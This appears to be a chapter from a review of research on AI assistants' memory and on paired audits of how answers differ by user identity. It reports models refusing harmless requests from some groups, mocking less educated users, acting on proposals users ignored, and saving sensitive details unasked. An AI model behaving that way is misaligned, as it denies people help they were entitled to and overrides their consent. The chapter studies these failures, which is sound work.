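A profile can include a judgement of a person as well as a list of traits. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, studied one such judgement with the trust game from behavioural economics. Player A has $10 and sends some of it to player B. The experimenter triples the amount, and B decides how much to give back. If A sends x dollars and B returns y, the share returned is

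r = y / 3x.

The researchers showed a model five past rounds and asked it to predict the share that B would return. They used the prediction to generate five new rounds, showed these to the model, and repeated the process 30 times. The effect of the starting figures fades with each repetition, and the predictions settle around the model's default estimate. Of the 20 models tested, GPT-4.1 produced predictions closest to the results of experiments with people, who returned 37 per cent on average.

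Yan and colleagues then replaced the anonymous player A with specific identities, including a doctor, an AI and public figures such as Mark Zuckerberg and Malala Yousafzai. GPT-4.1's average prediction ranged from 29.8 to 44.7 per cent depending on who had sent the money. If B had $30 to divide, A would get back about $9 at the low end and $13 at the high end.

Perceived warmth mattered much more than perceived competence. The researchers described four further personas, each high or low in warmth (W) and competence (C), and fitted the formula

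r = 0.184 + 0.161W + 0.017C + 0.086WC,

where high is 1 and low is 0. Someone cold and incompetent gets back about 18 per cent. Competence alone raises this to 20 per cent, warmth alone to 35, and both together to 45. The formula also explained 81 per cent of the variation among the doctor, the public figures and the other original personas, using GPT-4.1's own ratings of their warmth and competence.

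Player A takes the risk, so the figure shows how much GPT-4.1 expects someone else to repay each persona's trust, not how much the model itself trusts each persona. The researchers also told the model who the personas were instead of having it infer this from a conversation. The experiment shows that a description of a person can change a model's expectations in line with familiar stereotypes, but not that GPT-4.1 would withhold help from a user whose messages seemed cold.

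### Who decides what to save

An assistant can save a detail because the user asks it to, or because the system rates the detail as useful. ChatGPT can do both, according to OpenAI's documentation, but saving without a request is far more common in the largest set of real ChatGPT memories that researchers have analysed closely. That set comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR right of access and donated them. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries, which ChatGPT had written through an internal tool called "bio". Fifteen of the users had no entries.

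ChatGPT created 96 per cent of the entries without a detected request from the user. The researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found them in 84 cases. The search would have missed requests phrased differently, so the true share may be somewhat lower, but ChatGPT probably still created the great majority of entries without being asked.

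According to Dash and colleagues, 28 per cent of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, which can be anything from a first name to a diagnosis. The more sensitive data that the GDPR specially protects, such as health and religion, appeared in 7 per cent of entries, but 54 per cent of participants had at least one such entry. For 35 per cent of participants, the entries included health information. OpenAI says that it trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details unless asked. The percentages are approximate because the researchers labelled the entries with OpenAI's model GPT-4o, and its labels for these legal categories matched those of human annotators about 74 per cent of the time.

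The study also found psychological information in 52 per cent of entries, though much of it was not very intrusive. The category covers emotions, beliefs and intentions, but by far the most common type was desires, including ordinary preferences and goals. It includes both a note that someone wants to improve their self-regulation and a note that a user has been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. A user would probably mind the second kind of note much more.

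Dash and colleagues reported that 84 per cent of memories were grounded in what users had said. They counted how many of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's history, which included earlier memories that ChatGPT itself had written. When they compared the entries only with the user's own messages in the same conversation, the figure fell to 63 per cent. Shared words are also weak evidence that an entry is true. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana", which repeats the band's name but adds a guess.

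GPT-4o also judged whether each entry followed from the history. It rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries may have been correct, because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o could not see. On this evidence, most of ChatGPT's saved entries were faithful to the history, though even a small error rate can matter for someone with dozens of entries.

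OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's memory since the period these entries cover. ChatGPT now also draws on past chats, files and connected apps, so counting separate notes would miss much of the information it can use in an answer.

### How conversations become notes and return

A memory system usually condenses a conversation, because a long history takes more computation to process and may not fit into the model's input. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several designs that developers can add to an assistant. Mem0 extracts important facts from each exchange, compares them with similar stored entries, and adds, updates or deletes entries accordingly. A-Mem writes linked notes with keywords and tags, and revises related notes when a new one arrives. LangMem separates facts, events and procedures, and merges them in the background.

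When the user comes back, the software has to choose which notes to give the model. A common method converts the new message and every note into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the notes whose numbers point in the most similar direction. For a message q and a note m, the similarity is

cos(q, m) = q · m / (‖q‖ ‖m‖).

The software might then pass on the five highest-scoring notes. A note about Hanna's pregnancy would probably be among them for her ibuprofen question, but not for a question about spreadsheets. The calculation doesn't check whether a note is appropriate or still true.

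Condensing also loses information about where a note came from. "Joel is pregnant" is shorter than "Joel asked about morning sickness, perhaps for someone else", and a model that reads only the note will treat it as more certain.

### Invented details and unconfirmed proposals

The saved ChatGPT notes were mostly faithful, but models invent much more when they have to describe a user from little information. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people. The models then wrote dating profiles, chose birthday gifts, described the person's apartment and did three other personal tasks. In the paper's illustration, a model is told that a user is a software engineer, goes climbing and owns a cat, and it adds that the user is probably single, likes indie rock and lives in a minimalist apartment.

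A separate model sorted 143,616 claims about these people into four categories. On average, 26 per cent restated one of the facts, about a third were reasonable inferences, 10.5 per cent relied on stereotypes, and 31 per cent had no basis. The last two categories count as unsupported, and their combined share ranged from 35 per cent for the best model to 49 per cent for the worst. A human annotator checked a sample and agreed with the sorting model on whether a claim was unsupported in 95 per cent of cases.

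Some of the tasks practically require invention, such as describing an apartment from three facts about its owner's job and hobbies. In that task, 59 per cent of the claims were unsupported, against 27 per cent in the gift task. A user might enjoy a made-up apartment, but the harm begins if the system saves the description as fact. Sun and colleagues tested this only in a small pilot with two invented people. Over eight rounds of conversation, most models kept adding inferred attributes, typically 5 to 15 per round. The five models that added them fastest removed no more than 5 per cent of their earlier inferences. However, the instructions had told the models to preserve existing attributes, so the pilot is weak evidence of how a product with different instructions would behave.

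Asking a model to check its own claims helps only partly, and a low rate of self-reported guessing is a poor reason to trust a profile. Qwen3-8B classed 13 per cent of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classed 48.7 per cent that way. Within a single model, the self-check still separated better claims from worse ones to some extent. Across the 12 models, those that flagged the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most of them, but with so few models this could be a coincidence.

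Memory systems can also record the assistant's own proposals as the user's wishes. Suppose an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches on Hanna's behalf, and she changes the subject. If the system saves "decline sales pitches" as a standing instruction, it may later turn down an offer she wanted. Chen and colleagues built 160 scenarios of this kind, with matched histories in which the user either accepted or ignored the assistant's proposal. An assistant passed a pair only if it acted on the accepted proposal and asked before acting on the ignored one.

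Across four models and four memory systems, the pass rate never exceeded 23 per cent. An assistant that always asks for permission would also fail every pair, so a low score does not by itself show that assistants often act without consent. The researchers measured that separately and found that the model Qwen3.8-Flash, using the Mem0 system, carried out 26 per cent of the proposals that users had ignored. When they also gave the model the text of the assistant's proposals, but not whether the user had agreed, the figure rose to 53 per cent.

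When Chen and colleagues added back whether the user had accepted each proposal, Qwen's pass rate rose from 9 per cent, but only to 34. In other tests, the models had the full conversation and still often ignored what it showed about consent. An accurate record can therefore fail to affect what an assistant does, and so can a false one. If ChatGPT has wrongly noted that Joel is pregnant, for example, the note might make its answer to his question about ibuprofen worse but not affect its answer about spreadsheets. Only comparing the answers he gets with and without the note would show whether it changes how the assistant treats him.

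## Differences in accuracy, refusals and tone between groups of users

Researchers can make this kind of comparison without access to Joel's account. In a paired audit, they send an assistant the same request several times, changing only who the user appears to be, and compare the answers. The simplest audits make this change within a single conversation by adding a name, a short self-description or a different way of speaking. Researchers repeat the comparison over hundreds or thousands of requests to average out chance differences between answers.

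### Short biographies before exam questions

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin. In one, Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, writes that he "didn't get much schoolin'". In another, Alexei describes his Russian village in broken English. A third describes Dr Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate.

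The questions came from two public tests, with 1,000 from SciQ, which covers science, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Meta's Llama 3. Each model also answered the questions without a biography.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and non-native English speakers than when given no user biography. On SciQ, accuracy dropped clearly for Claude and less clearly for Llama, while GPT-4's drop was small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy fell most for the user with both little schooling and poor English.

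Jimmy's biography differs from Dr Williams's in more than education, since he also writes in dialect and likes fishing. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore ran another test with pairs of biographies that differed in education but had the same hobbies and similar language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No biography | US, more education | US, less education | Iran, more education | Iran, less education |
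|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Claude was clearly least accurate for the less educated Iranian user, who got 26 percentage points fewer correct answers on SciQ than a user who gave no biography. GPT-4's accuracy hardly differed between users in this test, though its SciQ score fell by two to three points in another test with less educated users. Llama's results show no consistent ranking. Every biography lowered its SciQ score, but the less educated American did better than the more educated one, and on TruthfulQA its score was highest for the less educated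 Iranian.

Claude 3 Opus also refused some users more often. It declined to answer 3.6 per cent of questions when given no biography and 10.9 per cent when the biography described a less educated user from abroad. The rate was 3.0 per cent for less educated Americans and 3.8 per cent for highly educated users from abroad, so neither trait had this effect alone. The other two models did not refuse more often when given a biography. Accuracy was the share of all questions answered correctly, so Claude's refusals account for part of its lower accuracy.

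The researchers read Claude's refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7 per cent of those to less educated users, compared with less than 1 per cent of those to highly educated users. When asked on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude told one user that the question had nothing to do with fishing, old cars or life in his Russian village, but gave other users the correct answer.

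Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted any response that did not choose one of the options as a refusal, so their refusal rate includes some responses that contain an answer, such as a sound explanation of the water cycle in mock broken English. In other examples, Claude wrote about "my village", as if it were Alexei, the person in the biography. It may have been imitating him instead of talking to him. That would still be a bad way to treat a user, but it is a different fault from deciding that he deserves less information.

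The researchers acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures and that people don't usually introduce themselves this way. The models are also old, dating from 2024 or earlier, although *Study*, an MIT News article about the paper's presentation at a conference in January 2026, still called them state-of-the-art. Later audits used different tasks as well as different models, so they cannot show directly whether this gap has closed. They do show that some newer models treat users almost alike on technical questions, and that large differences remain when users ask for advice.

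### User names in real ChatGPT requests

A few months after that paper, OpenAI published *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an audit that used far more realistic requests and varied only the user's first name, a much weaker clue about the user. ChatGPT can learn a name from its memory or from custom instructions, a profile that the user writes. At the time, it had access to the user's name in about 15 per cent of chats.

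The researchers took 1.1 million real English requests from ChatGPT Plus subscribers and had six OpenAI models answer the first message of each again with different names for the user. They grouped about 30 per cent of the requests into 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or giving career advice.

Reading the answers by hand would have been impractical and would have exposed private chats, so the researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to compare them. GPT-4o received a request and two answers, one written for a user with a woman's name and one for a user with a man's, but was not told which was which. It then assessed whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, and in which direction. Hiding the names was essential because when GPT-4o was told which answer belonged to whom, it called nearly any difference harmful, and often did so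 again after the researchers swapped the labels.

Two answers can also match a stereotype by chance. One user asked for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get teaching and the man engineering, and in another quarter it will be the other way round. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted one rate from the other. For a request x,

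h(x) = P(stereotyped pair) − P(reversed pair),

and the overall rating is the average of h(x) over all requests. In the coin-toss example, h is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. In reality, the name did affect which meaning ChatGPT chose, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some", which shows how little a single example can prove.

On a random sample of requests, the rating for gender stereotypes was below 0.1 per cent of pairs for every model. It was higher for open-ended tasks and highest for story writing, where it exceeded 2 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. The other models stayed below 1 per cent on every task. Ratings for racial stereotypes were generally lower, except on requests such as restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name.

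GPT-4o's ratings for gender correlated strongly with the average human rating (0.86, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation was weaker for race, falling to 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic-sounding and white-sounding names, so the low ratings for race are less trustworthy.

Eloundou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to rate the quality of answers from GPT-4o mini, then OpenAI's most widely used model, on criteria such as accuracy, completeness and politeness. They found no statistically significant difference by gender or race.

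Later training seems to reduce stereotyping. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for answers that people or other models rate highly. Across four models and four tasks, stereotype ratings were roughly 3 to 12 times lower after this stage than before it. For example, when asked "What is 44:4", GPT-4o mini before reinforcement learning gave a user named Melissa an answer about the ratio of adults to infants and a user named Anthony one about chromosomes. After reinforcement learning, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

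OpenAI tested its own products with its own model on data that nobody else can see, so outsiders cannot check the figures, though they can apply the method elsewhere. A larger limitation is that replaying one person's message under another person's name removes every difference in how people write and what they ask about. The result is good evidence that users would not get better answers by changing only their names, but it does not show whether their spelling or dialect affects the answers.

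### Library questions and computer code

A 2006 audit found that human librarians gave less complete and less courteous replies to emails signed with African American or Arab-sounding names. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models in a similar way. Each model played a librarian and replied to emails with ordinary questions, for example about a city's population in 1963 and 1993. The signature suggested the sender's sex and race, and a line below it gave their role, such as student or professor.

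The researchers then looked for words that were more common in replies to one group than another. They found no difference by race or ethnicity, and only one model showed a slight stereotype about women. Replies differed more by role, mainly in their formality and specialist terms, which Wang, Bradley and colleagues consider normal professional courtesy. These results are stronger evidence about tone than about accuracy, because a test of wording could miss a reply that sounded equally helpful but gave the wrong population.

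Accuracy is easier to measure on programming tasks, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 35,000 programs that two models wrote for coding problems unrelated to people. The prompts described the developer the model was helping, for instance as an Indian woman, using 18 personas that combined nationality, gender and experience.

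The personas affected how the models wrote. Up to 65 per cent of responses contained some sign of the user's background, such as a greeting from their culture. The effect on whether the code worked varied by model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.5 percentage points lower on average with a persona than without one, and 3.6 points lower with the worst-affected persona. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 3.4 to 5.7 points higher with a persona.

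Comparing each persona with no persona does not show how much the personas differ from each other. With GPT-OSS, all 18 developer personas got better results than an anonymous user, but the largest gain was only 2.3 points more than the smallest. Differences in coding style and ease of maintenance were negligible, and security flaws followed no pattern by persona. Revealing a nationality to these models would do a developer little harm, although the developer might not welcome a greeting based on it.

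### Advice about salaries

Exam questions and coding problems have right answers, which limits how far a stereotype can change a model's response. Advice gives a model more freedom. If Hanna and Joel were equally qualified and asked what salary to request for the same job, there would be no single correct figure to check the model's answers against.

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, used 86,000 requests to test whether AI advice differs by the user's gender. In the first experiment, job candidates aged 35 or 45 said whether they were men or women and asked for help negotiating for a job as a marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant. The recommended salary was on average $2,408 higher for men, and it was higher for men at every combination of age and job.

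The second experiment, with predictions registered in advance, signalled gender through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher amounts for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. The models also gave men a wider negotiating range.

The advice about other terms differed too. In the first experiment, 80 per cent of the recommendations to ask for childcare support went to women, and 89 per cent of those about working with clients went to men. In the second experiment, the models ranked 25 possible terms, placing remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men. Born and colleagues also asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The differences between the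 models' advice to women and men closely matched the adults' answers.

Some women and some men would welcome advice about parental leave, but the requests did not mention children or family plans, so the models' advice was based on the candidates' gender alone. The lower salary target is harder to defend, because the candidates had the same qualifications and women do not generally want to be paid less. The study did not include real negotiations, so it is unknown how much money a user would lose by following the advice. It also used only names typical of white Americans.

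In an earlier experiment, *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), GPT-4o's median recommendation differed by $23,000 depending on whether the prompt came from the employee or the employer. Some of that difference is ordinary adaptation, because the two sides want different outcomes. Even so, Claude Sonnet's gap between men and women is strikingly large, at about two-thirds of that amount.

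### Advice about eating and weight

A fuller, more direct answer can also be worse for the user. For *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) collected 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum, where a person may ask for help with a weight goal without seeing it as a symptom. A diet plan that would be reasonable for someone else can be dangerous for this person.

The researchers sent each question to three open models, once on its own and once with each of 16 short biographies. The biographies varied gender, race and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. Another model graded every answer in seven categories of risk, including encouraging disordered behaviour and helping to hide symptoms. An answer earned two points for low risk in a category, one for medium and none for high. The safety score was

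S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₇) / 14,

so an answer with low risk in every category scored 100 per cent.

Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 all gave safer answers to women than to men, and to white users than to Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally less than 5 percentage points. The gaps by body size were much larger. Users with a low BMI got safer answers by about 15 percentage points from Gemma 4 and GLM-5.2, and by 25 from Qwen3.6. A gap of 15 percentage points is about two of the 14 points available, equivalent to one category changing from low risk to high.

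Wang, Chu and colleagues connect this pattern with the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women. Unlike race, BMI has some medical relevance to a question about losing weight, and a model has good reason to respond cautiously when someone who is already underweight wants to lose more. But it is wrong to treat a heavier person who asks the same question on the same forum, in the same language, as probably safe, because eating disorders occur at every weight.

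The grading leaves some doubt about the smaller gaps. A clinician graded answers to 30 of the questions and chose the same risk level as the grading model 74 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, the model usually rated the risk lower. But the clinician saw only answers to questions without biographies, while the model also read the biographies. A stereotype in the grading model could therefore have affected the comparison between groups, though it is less likely to explain a gap of 25 points than one of 3.

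The refusal rate was only 0.04 per cent, so an audit of refusals alone would have found nothing wrong. Revealing something personal usually helped. For example, safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points when a biography mentioned an eating disorder.

### Blame for the same misconduct

Women fared worse in the salary study, but the pattern reverses when users admit to having done something wrong. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 situations in which the user has mistreated someone and asks whether their behaviour was reasonable. In one, the user keeps bees with a partner and has secretly spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else. Each situation has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

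In conflicts between partners, all ten models were harsher towards men than women. On average, they placed full blame on men 23 percentage points more often, used about three more punitive words per answer to men, and showed women more empathy. Gemini 3 Pro analysed the answers by counting punitive and sympathetic words, rating how serious each answer made the situation sound, and judging whether it put the whole blame on the user.

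| Model | Full blame, men | Full blame, women |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 76.7% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% | 66.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% |

These figures cover only conflicts between partners, where the two versions differ in more than the user's gender. The man has wronged his girlfriend and the woman her boyfriend, so the models might be reacting to the victim's gender instead. In the other half of the benchmark, which covers conflicts at work or in public, the second person has no stated gender. The gap in full blame there was only about 6 points, but it is better evidence of how the models treat the user, and it still favoured women in all ten models.

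The finding doesn't depend much on which model did the grading. GPT-5.4 agreed with Gemini about the direction of the gap in 97.5 per cent of comparisons. Three human annotators, who did not know the users' genders, compared 200 pairs of answers and also mostly agreed with the automatic ratings. Extra reasoning before answering did not reliably shrink the gap, and in tests within one model family, larger models were often more uneven.

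It is less obvious who is worse off. A man who reads a page of criticism may stop asking for advice, or he may realise that he should apologise. A woman who controls her boyfriend's money and receives sympathy has a more pleasant conversation but may get less help. Si and colleagues measured tone and the allocation of blame, but did not test which answer leads to better behaviour.

### Refusals by race, politics and football team

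Refusals are easier to count, but researchers disagree about how to define them. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two small open models 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In some prompts, the user was a sales executive who said he was Black, white or Singaporean. In the others, the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in standard American English, African American English or Singaporean English.

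Qwen3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma 3 12B refused the man who said he was Black 7.5 percentage points more often than the one who said he was white. When the instruction was in African American English and didn't mention race, the difference almost disappeared. Haq and Saldías conclude that explicit words about identity trigger the behavior learned in safety training but dialect does not, and that answers to dialect are also slightly more negative in tone.

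Only 38 of the 1,743 responses that the researchers classed as refusals were outright refusals. In the rest, Gemma typically asked for the full prompt or said that it did not understand. It did this for about 4 per cent of the sentences when the user wrote standard English and gave no biography, about 5 per cent with African American English, about 19 per cent for the white and Singaporean executives together, and about 28 per cent for the Black executive. Most of the increase thus came from putting any biography before an unfinished sentence, which may simply have confused the model. That does not explain the higher rate for the Black executive, who would have had to ask again more often than anyone else.

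Users' political views produced larger differences in an older model. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, had GPT-3.5 read a short self-introduction from the user before a request it sometimes refused. It refused to argue for a conservative position 44 per cent of the time when the user was conservative and 76 per cent when the user was liberal. For liberal positions, the rates were 68 per cent for conservatives and 40 per cent for liberals.

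Conservatives and liberals were each refused more often when they asked for the other side's arguments. If requests for each side's arguments are equally common, the average refusal rate is 56 per cent for conservatives and 58 per cent for liberals, so neither group does much worse overall. The harm is that people who want to understand their opponents get the least help.

GPT-3.5 also treated fans of American football teams more like conservatives when the team's supporters were more conservative, though the correlation was modest. It refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers more often across different kinds of request. A consistent difference based on an irrelevant detail is what an implicit ranking would look like on a small scale. With 32 teams in the league, though, one team's fans may have unusually high refusal rates by chance.

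Li and colleagues also reported more refusals when women, younger users and Asian Americans asked for forbidden information, such as how people cheat in exams. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each group consisted of five invented people, and the refusal rate for these requests also changed when the researchers replaced those five with five others from the same racial group.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) compared several causes of false refusals (refusals of harmless requests). The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task and then the user's persona. Newer models mostly refused less, though Gemma was an exception. Someone who keeps getting refused may therefore gain more from trying another assistant than from hiding who they are.

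### Rude and polite wording

Politeness is a form of conduct that users can choose, unlike their background, which they can't easily change. An assistant that gave worse answers to rude users would therefore be treating them according to their behaviour, even if nobody had told it to.

The first results suggested that rude users get more accurate answers. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, put polite or insulting phrases before 50 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o answered 80.8 per cent correctly when the user was very polite and 84.8 per cent when the user was very rude, a difference of two questions. In a larger study, also called *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) tested GPT-4o again on 50 questions and got 82.2 per cent for very polite users and 82.6 per cent for very rude ones.

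They also asked four models 570 questions from 57 subjects and added flattery and threats to the tones tested. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the seven tones.

| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
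| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

GPT-5-nano scored 11 points lower when users threatened it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored very slightly higher. Flash Lite scored lower for the user who called it the greatest of inventions than for the one who threatened to destroy it. A system that punished bad behaviour would have given the threatening user the worse results. The flattering and threatening phrases were also much longer than the others, so the irrelevant text may have distracted the smaller models more than its tone did.

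Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, found even smaller effects of tone when they tested three other models on 1,446 questions in six subjects. Rudeness lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout in some of the humanities subjects, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy hardly changed. When they pooled the subjects within each field, most of the differences became too small to distinguish from chance.

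In all of these experiments, an insult seldom made much difference to the answer that followed it. But because nothing carried over from one question to the next, the experiments cannot show whether an assistant would still treat the user differently a week later.

### Which groups lose consistently

The audits fall into three groups, depending on whether the people who do worse are those who already tend to be at a disadvantage.

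| Pattern | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An often disadvantaged group does worse | Claude 3 Opus gives less educated foreign users fewer correct answers and more refusals | Poole-Dayan and colleagues |
| | Four models recommend lower salaries for women | Born and colleagues |
| | Three models give less safe answers about eating to heavier, Black and Asian users | Wang, Chu and colleagues |
| | Gemma 3 more often fails to complete a task for a user who says he is Black | Haq and Saldías |
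| The difference points the other way | Ten models blame men more for the same misconduct | Si and colleagues |
| | Three models give less safe answers about eating to men | Wang, Chu and colleagues |
| | GPT-OSS writes more correct code for every persona than for an anonymous user | Gupta and colleagues |
| No meaningful difference | The quality of GPT-4o mini's answers doesn't depend on the user's name | Eloundou and colleagues |
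| | Six models answer library questions alike for all racial groups | Wang, Bradley and colleagues |
| | Politeness has little effect once subjects are pooled | Cai and colleagues |

Women get lower salary targets than men but more sympathy and safer advice about eating, so these results do not amount to an implicit ranking of one gender above the other across tasks. They fit better with separate stereotypes, each of which affects only certain questions. Still, a kinder answer about her relationship does not compensate a woman who loses money on a salary negotiation.

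The closest thing to a ranking is Claude 3 Opus's treatment of less educated users from abroad, who got worse results on both tests, more refusals and more mockery. This evidence comes only from exam questions put to one model that is now more than two years old. Newer audits usually cover a single kind of task, often with different models, so they can't show whether someone who gets worse pay advice from an assistant also gets worse help from it with everything else.

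## What changes when an assistant uses memory or personal data

In most of those audits, users gave the details about themselves in the conversation. An assistant with stored memory can also use facts that a user mentioned months ago and has forgotten mentioning, whether the user asks how to comfort a colleague, who is likely to win an election or which flight to book. Researchers measure the effect of those facts with paired audits that change only the stored information or switch the memory off. The effects they have found range from barely measurable shifts in emphasis to flights that cost hundreds of dollars more.

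### Reading emotions with a profile in memory

*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, which psychologists designed for people. Each of its 42 questions describes a situation and asks what the person in it most likely feels. In one, Kevin has been in the same job for a few years and is unexpectedly promoted. The right answer is joy, and the wrong ones include pride and relief.

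The researchers, from Amazon, wrote two versions of each of 30 invented users. The advantaged version of one historian holds an endowed chair at an Ivy League university, has inherited money and collects antique maps. The disadvantaged version teaches at three community colleges, rents a basement flat with mould and sells blood plasma to pay for library loans. The researchers gave the model one version as its memory of the user, then asked it about Kevin or another stranger whose feelings have nothing to do with the user's life.

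A person's background might still reasonably affect how they answer some questions, so Fang and colleagues asked human annotators whether two people with such different lives, both trying to be correct, would disagree. They dropped the nine questions for which at least a fifth of the judgements were "yes". Each of the 33 remaining questions is worth about 3 percentage points.

Seven models showed a statistically significant gap between the two kinds of profile. The table gives their percentage of correct answers.

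| Model | No profile | Advantaged | Disadvantaged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 | 5.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.8 | 64.4 | 62.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.9 | 83.3 | 82.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 | −6.9 |

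Seven of the 15 models showed a clear difference. Six of them did better when the user was advantaged, but the small model Qwen2.5 7B, which had the largest gap, did better when the user was disadvantaged. Even the 5-point gaps amount to fewer than two questions out of 33.

Having any profile in memory often mattered more than which profile it was. Llama 3.2 90B lost 20 points with the advantaged profile and 23 with the disadvantaged one. Distraction probably explains much of this. When Fang and colleagues put an unrelated earlier conversation before each question, Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 69 to 44 per cent. They also had two other models classify the errors and found that irrelevant profile details had influenced most of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B, which seldom used the profile in its reasoning, scored about 6 points higher with a profile than without one.

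Both versions of a profile are equally irrelevant to Kevin, so distraction does not explain why disadvantaged users did worse. Fang and colleagues checked whether the profiles' length, readability or emotional tone explained the gap and found almost no connection. For some models, the gap did depend on which questions were included. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap was 4.8 points on the full set of 42 questions, so most of it came from questions where annotators thought a person's background could legitimately change the answer.

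Real products rarely include everything they know about a user in every request. The researchers also tested a system that retrieved only the three sentences most relevant to each question. On the full test, this reduced Llama 4 Maverick's gap from 6.7 points to 3.7 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 4.8 to 4.0. In another test, they added a single fact about income, education or disability to more ordinary profiles, and none of the three models tested showed a significant difference. One of them was Llama 4 Maverick, which had one of the largest gaps with the full profiles. This test used only ten profiles and could have missed a small effect, but it suggests that a brief mention of low income has less effect than a page describing hardship.

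Gender, age, religion and ethnicity produced no consistent ranking either. Mistral Large V2 was about 6 points less accurate for Muslim users than for Christian ones, while most other models showed a smaller difference or none. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended less effective ways of coping to women than to men, though the difference shrank by about two-thirds when the model reasoned before answering. DeepSeek-R1 slightly favoured women. All these models date from 2024 or 2025.

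### ChatGPT in the last days before an election

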